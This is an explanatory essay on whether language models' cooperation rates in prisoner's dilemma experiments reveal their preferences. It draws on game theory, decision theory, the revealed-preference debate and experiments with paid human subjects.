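# Whether language model cooperation in game-theoretic tests reflects their preferences

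## The prisoner's dilemma, its payoffs, and what a preference is

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Researchers have had people play it since 1950. They now also have language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play it, and they often interpret a model's cooperation rate (the share of its decisions in which it cooperates) as a sign of what the model values.

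The same model can cooperate at very different rates in different tests. In Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, cooperated in 95 of 100 separate games. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it cooperated about half the time in a game with the same payoffs divided by 100. The newer models in *CoopEval*, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, almost always defected. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports the same split among nine models, where all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. If GPT-4o's answers expressed a stable preference for cooperation, its cooperation rate should not fall from 95% to about 50% when a different team runs the test.

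### The game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells the story behind the name. Two people are arrested for robbing a bank, and a prosecutor puts them in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that person goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only get them token sentences for possessing firearms. Staying silent is the cooperative choice, and confessing is defection.

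Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain it to an audience of psychologists. The table below shows the version that Tewolde and colleagues used, with points in place of prison terms. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
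|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns one point more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. The column player faces the same payoffs, so two players who each want as many points as possible will both defect and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. Any game has this structure, whatever the exact figures, if a player earns the most by defecting alone, the second most from mutual cooperation, the third most from mutual defection and the least by cooperating alone.

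Mixing the two actions does not help either. If a player cooperates with probability p and the other player with probability q, the first player earns 1 + 2q − p points on average. The first player controls only p, and raising it lowers their score. In *CoopEval*, the models answered with a probability for each action. Tewolde and colleagues saw cases in which GPT-4o correctly identified the dominant action in its written reasoning but still submitted a mixture in order to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability is useful in poker, but it has no benefit in a single prisoner's dilemma, where a fifty-fifty mixture earns half a point less on average than defection. Some of GPT-4o's cooperation may therefore come from confusion about strategy rather than regard for the other player.

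All of this holds for a one-shot game, which the players play only once, so they can't reward or punish each other later. In a repeated game, the same players meet for several rounds, and defecting now can lose a player points later. Suppose that after each round there is an 80% chance of another, as in *CoopEval*'s repeated version, so that a game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose also that the other player cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after, a strategy John Nash described in his comments on a draft of Flood's report on the game. A player who always cooperates can then expect 5 × 2 = 10 points. A player who always defects can expect 7, with 3 from the first round and 1 from each of the four further rounds expected on average. So a player who cares only about points has good reason to cooperate in a repeated game. Cooperation there is therefore weak evidence of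 a kinder motive, and one-shot games test for such a motive more cleanly.

Two games related to the prisoner's dilemma appear in the same studies. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money between itself and a partner who has no say. In the public goods game, each member of a group either keeps an endowment or pays it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it evenly among all members, so paying in helps the group but returns less to the payer than they put in.

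### Stated payoffs and utilities

The dominance argument proves that defecting earns more points, but whether a player should defect depends on whether the player wants points. In the story of the prisoners, both are stipulated to care much more about their own freedom than about the accomplice's welfare, but real players may not have such preferences.

A stated payoff is the number of points, dollars or years that the rules assign to a player for an outcome. A utility is a number that represents how strongly a player prefers an outcome, given everything the player cares about. The two can rank outcomes differently. Suppose a player values each point for the other player exactly as much as a point for itself. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 to this player, mutual defection is worth 2, and each outcome in which only one player cooperates is worth 3. If the other player cooperates, cooperating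 gives 4 and defecting gives 3; if the other player defects, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 2. Cooperation therefore dominates. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma in points, but this player faces no dilemma and makes no mistake by cooperating.

In *Testing game theory*, which discusses experiments with people, the economist Jörgen Weibull (2000) uses the term "game protocol" for the rules of play together with the material consequences. A protocol becomes a game only when one adds the players' preferences. Experimenters specify the protocol with great care but have usually just assumed the preferences. In Weibull's example, one person proposes to split money either 50/50 or 90/10, and the other can reject the 90/10 split, leaving both with nothing. Rejecting it looks irrational only if we assume that the person cares about nothing but money. Preferences can also depend on how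 an outcome came about, which a table of final payoffs doesn't record. Weibull notes, for example, that a person may not want to accept stolen money. People who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played for cash often do so for reasons like these.

Tewolde and colleagues explicitly assume, as standard game theory does, that an agent's utility function captures everything the agent cares about, and they add that their games are real dilemmas only if this is true. To make it true, they tell each model to maximize its own points. This is a sensible way to study strategic skill, but it means the experimenters supplied the preference themselves.

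### How a language model plays

A language model continues a text it is given, called the prompt. To have it play the game, a researcher writes the rules into the prompt, asks for a choice, and uses a program to extract the choice from the reply. In Li and Shirado's prompt, the model and a partner each had 100 points. Option A was to give the 100 points to the partner, who would receive double; Option B was to keep them. Each player ends up with 200 points if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, that player ends up with nothing and the other gets 300. These payoffs are the ones in the table above multiplied by 100. The prompt gave the model no aim and described everything else, including "preferable strategies", as uncertain.

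At each step of its reply, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The same prompt can therefore lead to cooperation on one run and defection on the next, so researchers repeat the question. If GPT-4o cooperates in 95 of 100 runs, that figure describes the distribution of one model's answers to one prompt, whereas the same figure from 100 people would describe a population. Another 100 runs would make the figure more precise but would not show what happens under a different prompt.

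The prompt in *CoopEval* differed from Li and Shirado's in several ways. It called the actions A0 and A1 and listed the points for each combination, without describing either action as giving. It asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering, and to answer in percentages, whereas Li and Shirado had asked for a choice. It also included the sentence "Your objective is to maximize your total points". Any of these differences could have lowered GPT-4o's cooperation rate, and we can't tell which did from these two studies alone. The answer format is a plausible cause. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested four models on five decisions from economic games and found that replacing open answers with multiple choice significantly changed the results in 55% of the model-decision combinations.

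A model's response to a prompt also depends on its training. Developers first train it to predict a huge body of text, which includes a good deal of game theory and human kindness. They then train it further on people's judgments of its answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Li and Shirado suggest that this later stage favours cooperative answers, which would explain GPT-4o's 95, but they did not test this. Developers also train some models, called reasoning models, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Other models will do so if prompted.

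Economists pay the people in their experiments so that the points are worth something to them. Language models normally receive no payment. Wang, Yao and colleagues state that researchers cannot apply real monetary rewards to models, and they doubt whether models have a utility function of their own for such rewards to act on. Of the twelve published studies they reviewed, four described a hypothetical payment in the prompt, six did not, and two did so for some tasks only.

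In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. They promised payment for correct answers in some of the prompts, but this had no detectable effect on accuracy. The result is only limited evidence that promised money doesn't influence models, because they solved every addition problem without it and may have lacked the ability to do better on the harder tasks. Choosing between two payoffs also differs from trying to get a sum right. Still, a model that cooperates in one of these games gives up nothing that it would otherwise have received, and the partner in the prompt may not exist.

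Some experiments attach a real consequence to the choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then start work on the task they had picked. The consequence is modest, but a prisoner's dilemma in a prompt usually has none.

### Three meanings of "the model's preference"

When someone says that a model prefers to cooperate, they may have any of three things in mind.

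A model's "preference" may mean its instructed goal, the aim that the prompt gives it. If a model is told to maximize its own points and then defects, it has understood the payoff table and followed its instructions. We shouldn't conclude from this that the model is selfish, just as we wouldn't conclude that a lawyer is greedy because she bargained hard for a client.

"Preference" may mean a trained model's default disposition, or how it tends to choose when the prompt sets no aim. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense, for a stable disposition to choose some things over others, and so leave aside whether models are conscious or feel anything. These dispositions vary widely between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) put 25 models through the same repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same prompt,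 and their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. A default can also shift with the character the model is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a measure of preference read from a model's internal activity scored harmful tasks below harmless ones, but the order flipped when the model took on an evil persona. A default disposition may therefore belong to the helpful assistant that developers train the model to play, and be a poor guide to the same model in another role.

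A preference can also mean a motive that guides behaviour in other tasks. When we say that a person cares about others, we expect this to show when they divide up work or report a mistake, not only when they choose from a payoff table. Consistent choices do not establish a motive of this kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) took outcomes that models ranked coherently in pairwise comparisons and offered them as incentives in four writing tasks, including grant abstracts and translations. The models wrote no better for the outcomes they had ranked higher. Those outcomes were not moves in a game, so the result does not settle whether cooperation reflects such a motive.

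Distinguishing these meanings makes GPT-4o's two cooperation rates less strange. Li and Shirado's prompt set no goal, so the 95 cooperative choices reflect at least a default disposition under that wording. It is unclear whether a motive lies behind them. The *CoopEval* prompt set a selfish goal, so a model that obeyed would defect, whatever else it might care about. Oddly, GPT-4o still cooperated half the time.

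## Theory: what a choice in a game can reveal

If the numbers in a payoff table are utilities, someone who cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma either isn't maximizing utility or doesn't accept dominance as a reason to defect. If the numbers are only points or dollars, cooperating may be the best choice for a player who cares about something that isn't in the table.

In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that the usual story about prisoners is misleading because readers have to pretend not to care about their accomplice. Most people would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit them, even for a higher payoff. They may still prefer mutual defection to cooperating alone. A player with these preferences does best by matching the partner's choice, so neither action dominates. Yudkowsky doubts that telling people to be selfish can fix this, and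 compares it to telling a jury to forget how events turned out.

Yudkowsky restores the dilemma by changing the other player. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. Humanity can produce the substance only by working with a machine from another universe, which cares only about paperclips and wants the substance to make them. Each side gets one chance to seize more of the substance, but seizing destroys some of it. If neither side seizes any, two billion people live and the machine gets two paperclips. If both do, one billion people live and the machine gets one paperclip. If only humanity does, three billion people live and the machine gets no paperclips. If only the machine does, nobody lives and it gets three paperclips.

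The numbers are those in the standard table from the previous section, but they stand for billions of lives for one player and paperclips for the other. The machine can't suffer or feel betrayed, so most readers really want the outcome in which humanity alone defects. Sympathy and fairness no longer give them a reason to cooperate, so anyone who still wants to cooperate needs another kind of reason, such as a belief that the machine will reason the same way.

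### Three players who cooperate

In the standard table, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and adds 2 to the other player's score, whatever the other player does, so an altruist may prefer to cooperate. Let an altruist's utility be its own points plus *a* times the other player's points, where *a* is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for a player who values both players' points equally. If the other player cooperates, the altruist gets 2 + 2*a* by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the other player defects, it gets 3*a* by cooperating and 1 + *a* by defecting. In both cases, cooperating is at least as good when *a* is 1/2 or more, so the altruist doesn't need to predict what the other player will do. It can value its own points up to twice as much as the other player's and still have no reason to defect.

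A player may also cooperate because it dislikes unequal outcomes. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of this in 1999 and defended it against critics in *On Inequity Aversion* (2009). In a two-player game, a player's utility is its own points minus α times the gap if it is behind, or β times the gap if it is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as unpleasant as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2 and mutual defection 1, because neither player is ahead. Defecting alone earns 3 points but puts the player 3 points ahead, so it is worth 3 − 3β. Cooperating alone earns nothing and leaves the player 3 points behind, so it is worth −3α.

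This player's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to the other player's cooperating. Cooperating has an expected utility of 2p − 3α(1 − p), and defecting has an expected utility of p(3 − 3β) + (1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when

p(3β − 1) ≥ (1 − p)(1 + 3α).

The left side is what the player gains by cooperating with a cooperator, and the right side is what it loses by cooperating with a defector, each weighted by its probability. If β is below 1/3, the player defects whatever it believes. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.6, the condition becomes 0.8p ≥ 3.4(1 − p), so p must be at least about 0.81. Such a player dislikes coming out ahead enough to cooperate when it is sure its partner will, but it defects if it thinks the partner has a 75% chance of cooperating. A low cooperation rate among such players would show distrust rather than selfishness.

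Even a selfish player may cooperate if it expects the other player to choose as it does. Two copies of one language model with the same prompt might be in this position. Suppose their choices match with probability q. A player that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects an average of 2q points from cooperating (2 if the choices match, 0 if they don't) and 3 − 2q from defecting (1 if they match, 3 if they don't). It therefore expects to do at least as well by cooperating when q is 3/4 or more.

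Suppose this selfish player thinks that its partner will cooperate with probability c if the player cooperates, and with probability d if the player defects. Cooperating is then worth 2c points on average and defecting 1 + 2d, so the player will cooperate only if c exceeds d by at least 1/2. Even if it is certain that its partner will cooperate regardless, so that c = d = 1, it defects to earn 3 points instead of 2. The inequality-averse player would cooperate if it were equally certain.

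### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers disagree about whether expecting a match is a good reason to cooperate. Under evidential decision theory, a player judges each action by the results it should expect given that it takes that action. Cooperating is evidence that the partner cooperates too, so the calculation with q is correct, and a selfish player should cooperate when q is above 3/4.

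Under causal decision theory, a player counts only what its action would cause. The players choose separately, so a player can't change the probability p that its partner cooperates. Cooperating is therefore worth 2p and defecting 1 + 2p, which makes defecting better by one point, as in the dominance argument. A causal decision theorist might say that cooperating in order to have a cooperative partner is the same mistake as avoiding doctors in order to be healthy. People who visit a doctor are more likely to be ill than people who stay at home, but staying at home doesn't cure an illness.

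Defenders of evidential decision theory can answer that if q is close to 1, players who cooperate nearly always earn 2 points and players who defect nearly always earn 1. Causal decision theorists reply that each cooperator would have earned one more point by defecting against the same partner. Both claims are true, but the two sides disagree about which comparison should guide a choice, and further facts about the payoffs will not settle this.

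Hofstadter (1985), in *Sanity and Survival*, emphasized that the dilemma is virtually identical for any two people who face it. If they also reason alike, they should expect to reach the same answer, which leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection as possible outcomes. Hofstadter called this way of reasoning superrationality. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, rejects arguments of this type, including Kant's rule that one should act only on maxims one could will as universal laws, and a question Binmore's mother used to ask, what would happen if everybody behaved like that. Binmore replies that if one person's behaviour won't change what others do, it doesn't matter what would happen if everybody behaved the same way. A reader of *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly argued that humanity should defect in the paperclip case because its choice has no causal influence on the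 machine's.

Thus, two selfish players with the same utilities and beliefs can make different choices because they decide in different ways. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator is not kinder. Researchers can study how language models decide directly by telling a model how similar its partner is to it, which changes q without changing the points.

### What a single choice leaves open

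Suppose a player cooperates once and we know nothing else about it. It could be an altruist with a ≥ 1/2, an inequality-averse player who trusts its partner to cooperate, or a selfish player who follows evidential decision theory and expects its partner's choice to match its own. Economists call this an identification problem. Many combinations of preferences, beliefs and decision rules lead to the same choice, so we can't tell from the choice alone which combination produced it.

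Real players may also combine several of these reasons in amounts that would be too small on their own. For an altruist who also treats its choice as evidence, cooperation is best when

2a + (c − d)(2 − a) ≥ 1.

The first term is the value of the two points that the player gives away. The second is the value of the evidence that the player's cooperation gives that the partner will cooperate too, which would give the player 2 points and take 1 from the partner. Suppose a player has a = 0.25 and expects a match with probability 0.65, so that c − d is 0.3. The left side is then 1.025, which is more than 1, so the player cooperates. Its altruism is half of what it would need if it had no expectation of a match, and its match probability of 0.65 is below the 0.75 that a selfish player would need.

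Repeating the same game doesn't solve the problem, because an altruist with a = 0.6 and one with a = 1 will both cooperate every time. A cooperation rate between 0% and 100% doesn't measure a either. If half of a group cooperates, half of its members may be altruists, or all of them may dislike inequality and half may expect their partners to defect.

Some cooperation may not come from weighing these outcomes. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), Binmore notes that somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma, and suggests that the game triggers a social norm they follow in everyday life. Everyday dealings are mostly repeated games, in which even selfish people can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who defects. People still follow a norm that evolved for those games when they play a one-shot game in a laboratory, even though it may not suit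 that game. Binmore's example is a public goods game among the Orma of East Africa. The research assistants at once recognized it as *harambee*, the local practice of collecting money for projects such as schools. The villagers gave generously, perhaps because they were used to their neighbours enforcing contributions, though nobody did so in the game.

In *Social Preferences in Experimental Economics*, Woodward (2008) argues that players who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with money payoffs may care about each other's earnings, or they may be selfish people who carry over a strategy from ordinary life, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Woodward also reviews evidence against the idea that people carry over such habits blindly. For example, people cooperate more when they meet the same partner again, so they can tell one-shot and repeated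 games apart. But the inference from cooperation to social preferences remains uncertain, because if people treat the two kinds of game differently, whatever makes them cooperate in the one-shot game may not be what makes them cooperate in ordinary life.

Habit is an especially plausible explanation when language models cooperate, because they learn from text in which people mostly deal with each other more than once. A model could reproduce the cooperative response that usually follows a description of two partners without representing either player's payoffs. A one-shot cooperation rate can neither confirm nor refute this hypothesis.

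### Observations that separate the explanations

Other observations can distinguish players who make the same choice in the original game. The table below shows what each of the three players would do in four other situations. It assumes a = 0.6 for the altruist, α = 0.8 and β = 0.6 for the inequality-averse player, and q = 0.8 for the selfish player, who follows evidential decision theory. With these values, all three cooperate in the original game if the inequality-averse player is confident enough that its partner will cooperate.

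| Situation | Altruist | Inequality-averse player | Selfish player who expects a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner has already defected, and the player knows it | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| The partner has already cooperated, and the player knows it | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Dictator game with 12 points, in which the partner receives double what the player gives | Gives 12 | Gives 4 | Gives 0 |
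| Same game, but with the partner's points doubled in every cell | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |

A player that is told its partner's move no longer has to guess what the partner did. The inequality-averse player then matches that move, because matching keeps the scores equal. The selfish player defects whether the partner cooperated or defected, because its own choice is no longer evidence about a move it doesn't know. Only the altruist cooperates with a partner it knows has defected, giving up 1 point so that the partner gains 2.

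The dictator game removes the partner's choice, so there is nothing to match and the selfish player gives nothing. Whether an altruist gives depends on the exchange rate. In an ordinary dictator game, where the partner receives one point for each point given, an altruist with a = 0.6 also keeps everything, because it values the partner's point at only 0.6 of its own. An experimenter who saw this might wrongly conclude that the player's cooperation had nothing to do with altruism. When the partner receives double, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each point given is worth 1.2 to the altruist, so it gives everything. At that rate, the inequality-averse player gives 4 of its 12 points, which leaves both players with 8.

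Making cooperation more productive reveals little about why a player cooperates, because it encourages both altruists and selfish players who expect a match. Suppose cooperation still costs 1 point but gives the partner m points instead of 2. The altruist now cooperates when a is at least 1/m, and the selfish player who expects a match cooperates when c − d is at least 1/m. Changing only the partner's points distinguishes the two better. If those points double in every cell, the altruist needs a to be only 1/4, and the selfish player's condition doesn't change. The inequality-averse player in the table now defects even against a partner certain to cooperate, because mutual cooperation would give it 2 points and the partner 4.

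Experimenters can also ask players what they expect the partner to do. If a player cooperates while putting the chance of a cooperative partner at 50%, inequality aversion with the values used here can't explain the choice. To test whether the player expects the partner to match its choice, the experimenter has to ask what the partner will do if the player cooperates and what it will do if the player defects, since a selfish player's decision depends on the difference between the two predictions. A player may choose first and then report whatever belief makes the choice look sensible. A language model's stated probability is also a response to a prompt, and may not reflect what led to its choice.

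These tests still can't always separate a player's motives. A player who returns a known partner's cooperation may dislike inequality, or may want to reward kindness. In *Understanding Social Preferences*, Charness and Rabin similarly criticize attributing cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas to a dislike of unequal payoffs, since the usual games don't separate this from other motives. They designed simple games to separate them. They found that their subjects cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially those of the worst off, than about reducing differences, and that subjects became less willing to sacrifice for people who wouldn't do the same. A fixed value of a can't describe this last pattern, which depends on how the other person has behaved.

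### The dispute over revealed preference

Experimenters use the tests above to infer preferences, which they assume lie behind a player's choices. Some economists object to that assumption. A revealed preference is one inferred from choices, and on the strictest view a preference is nothing more than the choices themselves. Binmore has defended a version of this view for the payoffs in games.

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes Binmore's account of payoffs before arguing against it. To fill in the payoff table for a player named Adam, Binmore first asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had cooperated. If Adam would defect, the theorist writes a larger number for defecting alone than for mutual cooperation. Binmore then asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had defected, and fills in the other two numbers in the same way.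 If Adam would defect in both cases, he is in a prisoner's dilemma, and if he is consistent he will also defect without knowing Eve's choice. On this account, anyone who cooperates is playing some other game. It also makes no sense to say that Adam defects because defecting has the higher utility, since the utility only records that he would defect.

Binmore's two questions correspond to the first two rows of the table above. The selfish player who expects a match defects in both rows, so by Binmore's procedure its payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Yet it cooperates when it doesn't know the partner's choice. Binmore would call this player inconsistent, while an evidential decision theorist would say that its preferences stayed the same and only its evidence changed. The definition of payoffs doesn't settle this disagreement, because Binmore also needs the principle that a player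 who would act the same way on learning either of the partner's possible choices should act that way without knowing the choice. The two decision theories disagree about this principle.

Lehtinen agrees with Binmore that players should defect if the payoff table really gives their utilities, and that cooperation shows the table is incomplete. But Lehtinen objects to deriving the utilities from play. A player in a prisoner's dilemma chooses between two actions, not among the four outcomes, so the choice can't show how the player ranks all four. Asking what Adam would do if he already knew Eve's choice is asking about a different situation from the game. Lehtinen adds that if theorists may use such hypothetical choices, they should also ask Adam to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and he would choose mutual cooperation.

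In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Hausman makes a related objection. In the payoff table, each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates. Neither player's own choices could reveal this preference, because neither chooses the other's action. Hausman concludes that preferences are states of mind that explain choices only in combination with beliefs. His earlier article, *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), recommends abandoning the notion of revealed preference.

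A player's choice in a game depends on its beliefs as well as its preferences. Suppose a model mixes up two options called A0 and A1, and picks the cooperative one believing that it is defecting. Its choice looks generous, but its preference may be entirely selfish. A selfish player may also cooperate because it wrongly thinks there will be another round. The choice alone doesn't show what the player believed, either. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and endogenous beliefs in games*, argue that explaining choices in games requires a separate psychological theory of how players form beliefs. If an experimenter observes only the choice, what they assume about the player's beliefs determines what they conclude about its preferences, and vice versa.

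In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) argue that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena that nobody observes directly, like electrons, and that treating them this way fits the best scientific practice. Behaviourists hold instead that preferences and beliefs merely redescribe what people do. A behaviourist studying a language model would describe only its default disposition, whereas a mentalist would also ask whether a motive explains that disposition.

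### Measuring preferences before testing the theory

If preferences are separate from the choices they explain, experimenters should try to measure the two separately. Weibull argues for this using the proposal game from the previous section, in which one person offers a 50/50 or a 90/10 split and the other may reject the 90/10 split. Economists used to predict that the proposer would offer 90/10 and the responder would accept. Weibull breaks this prediction into five assumptions: the responder prefers 10 to nothing, the responder acts on that preference, the proposer knows both of these things, the proposer prefers 90 to 50, and the proposer acts on that preference. When proposers offer 50/50, at least one assumption must be false, but the offer doesn't show which. Critics who concluded that game theory had failed took for granted that the assumptions about preferences were correct.

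If there are no ties, each player can rank the game's three possible courses of play in six ways, so the same rules and the same money allow 36 different games. A prisoner's dilemma has four outcomes, which each player can rank in 24 ways. That gives 576 pairs of rankings, and only one matches the standard table. An experimenter who calls a game a prisoner's dilemma based on its points assumes that the players have that pair of rankings.

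Weibull proposes asking people to rank the possible courses of play before they play. One round may not be enough, because one person's ranking can depend on another's. For example, someone may want to share with a generous partner but not with a stingy one. The experimenter would therefore publish the rankings, let people revise them, and repeat this until nobody wanted to change. This might never end, as in Weibull's example of two siblings, where the younger always wants the same ranking as the elder and the elder always wants a different one. People who know they will play afterwards may also have reason to misreport what they want.

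How much a player values an outcome may also depend on what else could have happened. In an experiment Weibull cites, how often people rejected an unequal offer depended on the alternatives the proposer had passed over. A 90/10 split looks mean if the alternative was 50/50 but fairly decent if it was 100/0. This is why Weibull asks about whole courses of play. It also means a preference measured in one game may not carry over to another game with some of the same outcomes.

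Putting more and more into preferences can make a theory of choice untestable. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, distinguishes the claim that people maximize their stated payoffs, which experiments have refuted, from the claim that they maximize utility, which no experiment could refute. With enough freedom in choosing the utility function, a theorist can fit any behaviour, including that of nonhuman organisms. Guala (2005), in *Has Game Theory Been Refuted?*, disagrees about game theory in particular, arguing that it is not a tautology and that refining the players' preferences can't accommodate every anomaly. If Guala is right, measuring preferences first makes the theory testable, because once the experimenter has fixed them, a surprising choice counts against the theory and can't be explained away by a new preference.

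Binmore's standard is close to this. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore accepts that any consistent behaviour fits some utility function and asks whether the function predicts what the same people will do in new situations. Binmore thinks it doesn't when people are playing a game for the first time, and that modelling them as maximizing anything is a waste of time. The main target is Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion. Binmore repeats Avner Shaked's objection that the data Fehr and Schmidt used to set the model's parameters, α and β, only restrict them to a range, so picking particular values uses information that shouldn't have gone into the prediction. Fehr and Schmidt replied that the criticism is unfounded.

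So although Binmore defines payoffs by choices, he is among the least willing to infer from a newcomer's cooperation that the player cares about others. His critics would not infer this from a single choice either, because they think a choice reveals a preference only to someone who already knows what the player believed. On either view, a claim that a language model cooperates because it values its partner's payoff should come with a prediction, such as how much the model will give when the partner has no choice to make.

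## Experiments with people paid in money

Economists have run many of these tests on people, who keep the money they earn. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, about a fifth to three quarters of choices are cooperative, depending on the payoffs and the players. If people wanted only money and understood the game, they would never cooperate.

### What moves the rate

In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each make a single choice. The experimenters drew the payoff table on a board, explained every outcome and called the actions A and B. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned $7 and the cooperator earned $1. If both defected, each earned $2. The four versions of the game differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation,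 which was $3, $4, $5 or $6 per player. As this payoff rose, the cooperation rate went from 23% to 60%.

After choosing, the players answered a surprise question about what percentage of people had cooperated. A guess within five percentage points earned $3. Another 199 people read the instructions and guessed without playing.

| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Cooperation rate | Average guess of cooperators | Average guess of defectors | Average guess of people who didn't play |
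|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 23% | 47% | 28% | 46% |
| $4 | 34% | 59% | 35% | 53% |
| $5 | 51% | 65% | 30% | 56% |
| $6 | 60% | 68% | 43% | 63% |

Players who expected more cooperation were more likely to cooperate. Only one of the 24 who guessed below 10% cooperated, compared with all 12 who guessed 90% or more. Simple altruism doesn't predict this. Cooperating with a defector costs $1 in every version and gives the partner $5 more. In the $5 version, cooperating with a cooperator costs $2 and gives the partner only $4 more, so an altruist has more reason to cooperate when expecting defection. Players who dislike inequality, or who want to return a kindness, have more reason to cooperate when they expect cooperation.

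The choices may also have influenced the guesses. Cooperators guessed about 26 percentage points higher than defectors who faced the same payoffs, perhaps because people assume that others resemble them, or because they want to justify what they did. The guesses of people who didn't play also rose with the payoff, so payoffs affect expectations even when there is no choice to justify, but this doesn't prove that expectations caused the choices.

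Raising the payoff from mutual cooperation makes cooperation more productive, but it also shrinks the extra amount a player can earn by defecting against a cooperator. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) separated these effects in three experiments with 1,993 participants. In their main design, mutual cooperation always paid 500 points, which were worth money. They varied the other payoffs to create eight games, one for each combination of high or low efficiency, temptation and risk. Efficiency is the fraction of the 500 points that each player loses if both defect (0.2 or 0.6). Temptation is the fraction of their payoff that a lone defector would lose by cooperating instead (0.17 or 0.38). Risk is the fraction of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating while the other defects (0.55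 or 0.90).

In a preliminary experiment, 62 people played 15 games with a wide range of payoffs, and cooperation rates ran from 37% to 77%. Next, 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played the eight games without learning any results in between. Finally, 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers played one of the eight games each.

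Higher efficiency raised cooperation in all three experiments. Among people who played only one game, cooperation was about 8 percentage points higher in the four high-efficiency games than in the other four. Risk had no detectable effect in any experiment. Temptation lowered cooperation only among people who played all eight games, and Gächter and colleagues suggest that these players noticed the temptation because they saw it change. If so, how people respond to a payoff depends partly on which other payoffs they have seen.

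Cooperation also depended on who was playing. Depending on the game, 28% to 49% of the Nottingham students cooperated, compared with 40% to 60% of the Mechanical Turk workers who played the same eight games. The names of the actions had an effect as well. Most people who played a single game seem to have expected their partner to choose whichever action was called A, whatever the payoffs.

Several motives could explain the response to efficiency. Gächter and colleagues list dislike of inequality, concern for total earnings and satisfaction in doing the right thing, as well as the belief that cooperating makes one's partner more likely to cooperate.

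### Altruism and reputation

In a repeated game, a selfish player may cooperate to build a reputation. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that this can happen even when everyone knows which round is the last. If players think there is a small chance that their partner is a genuine cooperator, who will cooperate until someone defects, a selfish player can profit by imitating one in the early rounds. The theory predicts no cooperation in one-shot games.

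*Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) compared one-shot and repeated games at the University of Iowa. Forty players each played 20 one-shot games against 20 different partners, in an order that prevented anyone's choice from affecting how later partners treated them. They cooperated 38% of the time in the first ten games and 22% in the last ten. Another 30 people played ten one-shot games, then two repeated games of ten rounds each. They cooperated 52% of the time in the first repeated game and 57% in the second.

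The players earned points, and more points meant a better chance of winning $1 in a lottery after each round. Economists use this method to remove the influence of attitudes to risk, because a person who wants only the dollar should try to earn as many points as possible, whether they are cautious or like to gamble. The method brings points closer to utilities, but it can't remove any satisfaction a player gets from cooperating.

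Cooper and colleagues modelled such satisfaction as a bonus that some players, whom they called altruists, receive for cooperating. They classed players as altruists if they cooperated in more than half of the last ten one-shot games, and as egoists if in fewer than half. They found that 12.5% were altruists and 85% were egoists. The egoists still cooperated 14% of the time on average, which the researchers modelled as mistakes. Because egoists far outnumbered altruists, they made more than half of the cooperative choices in those games (48 of 89).

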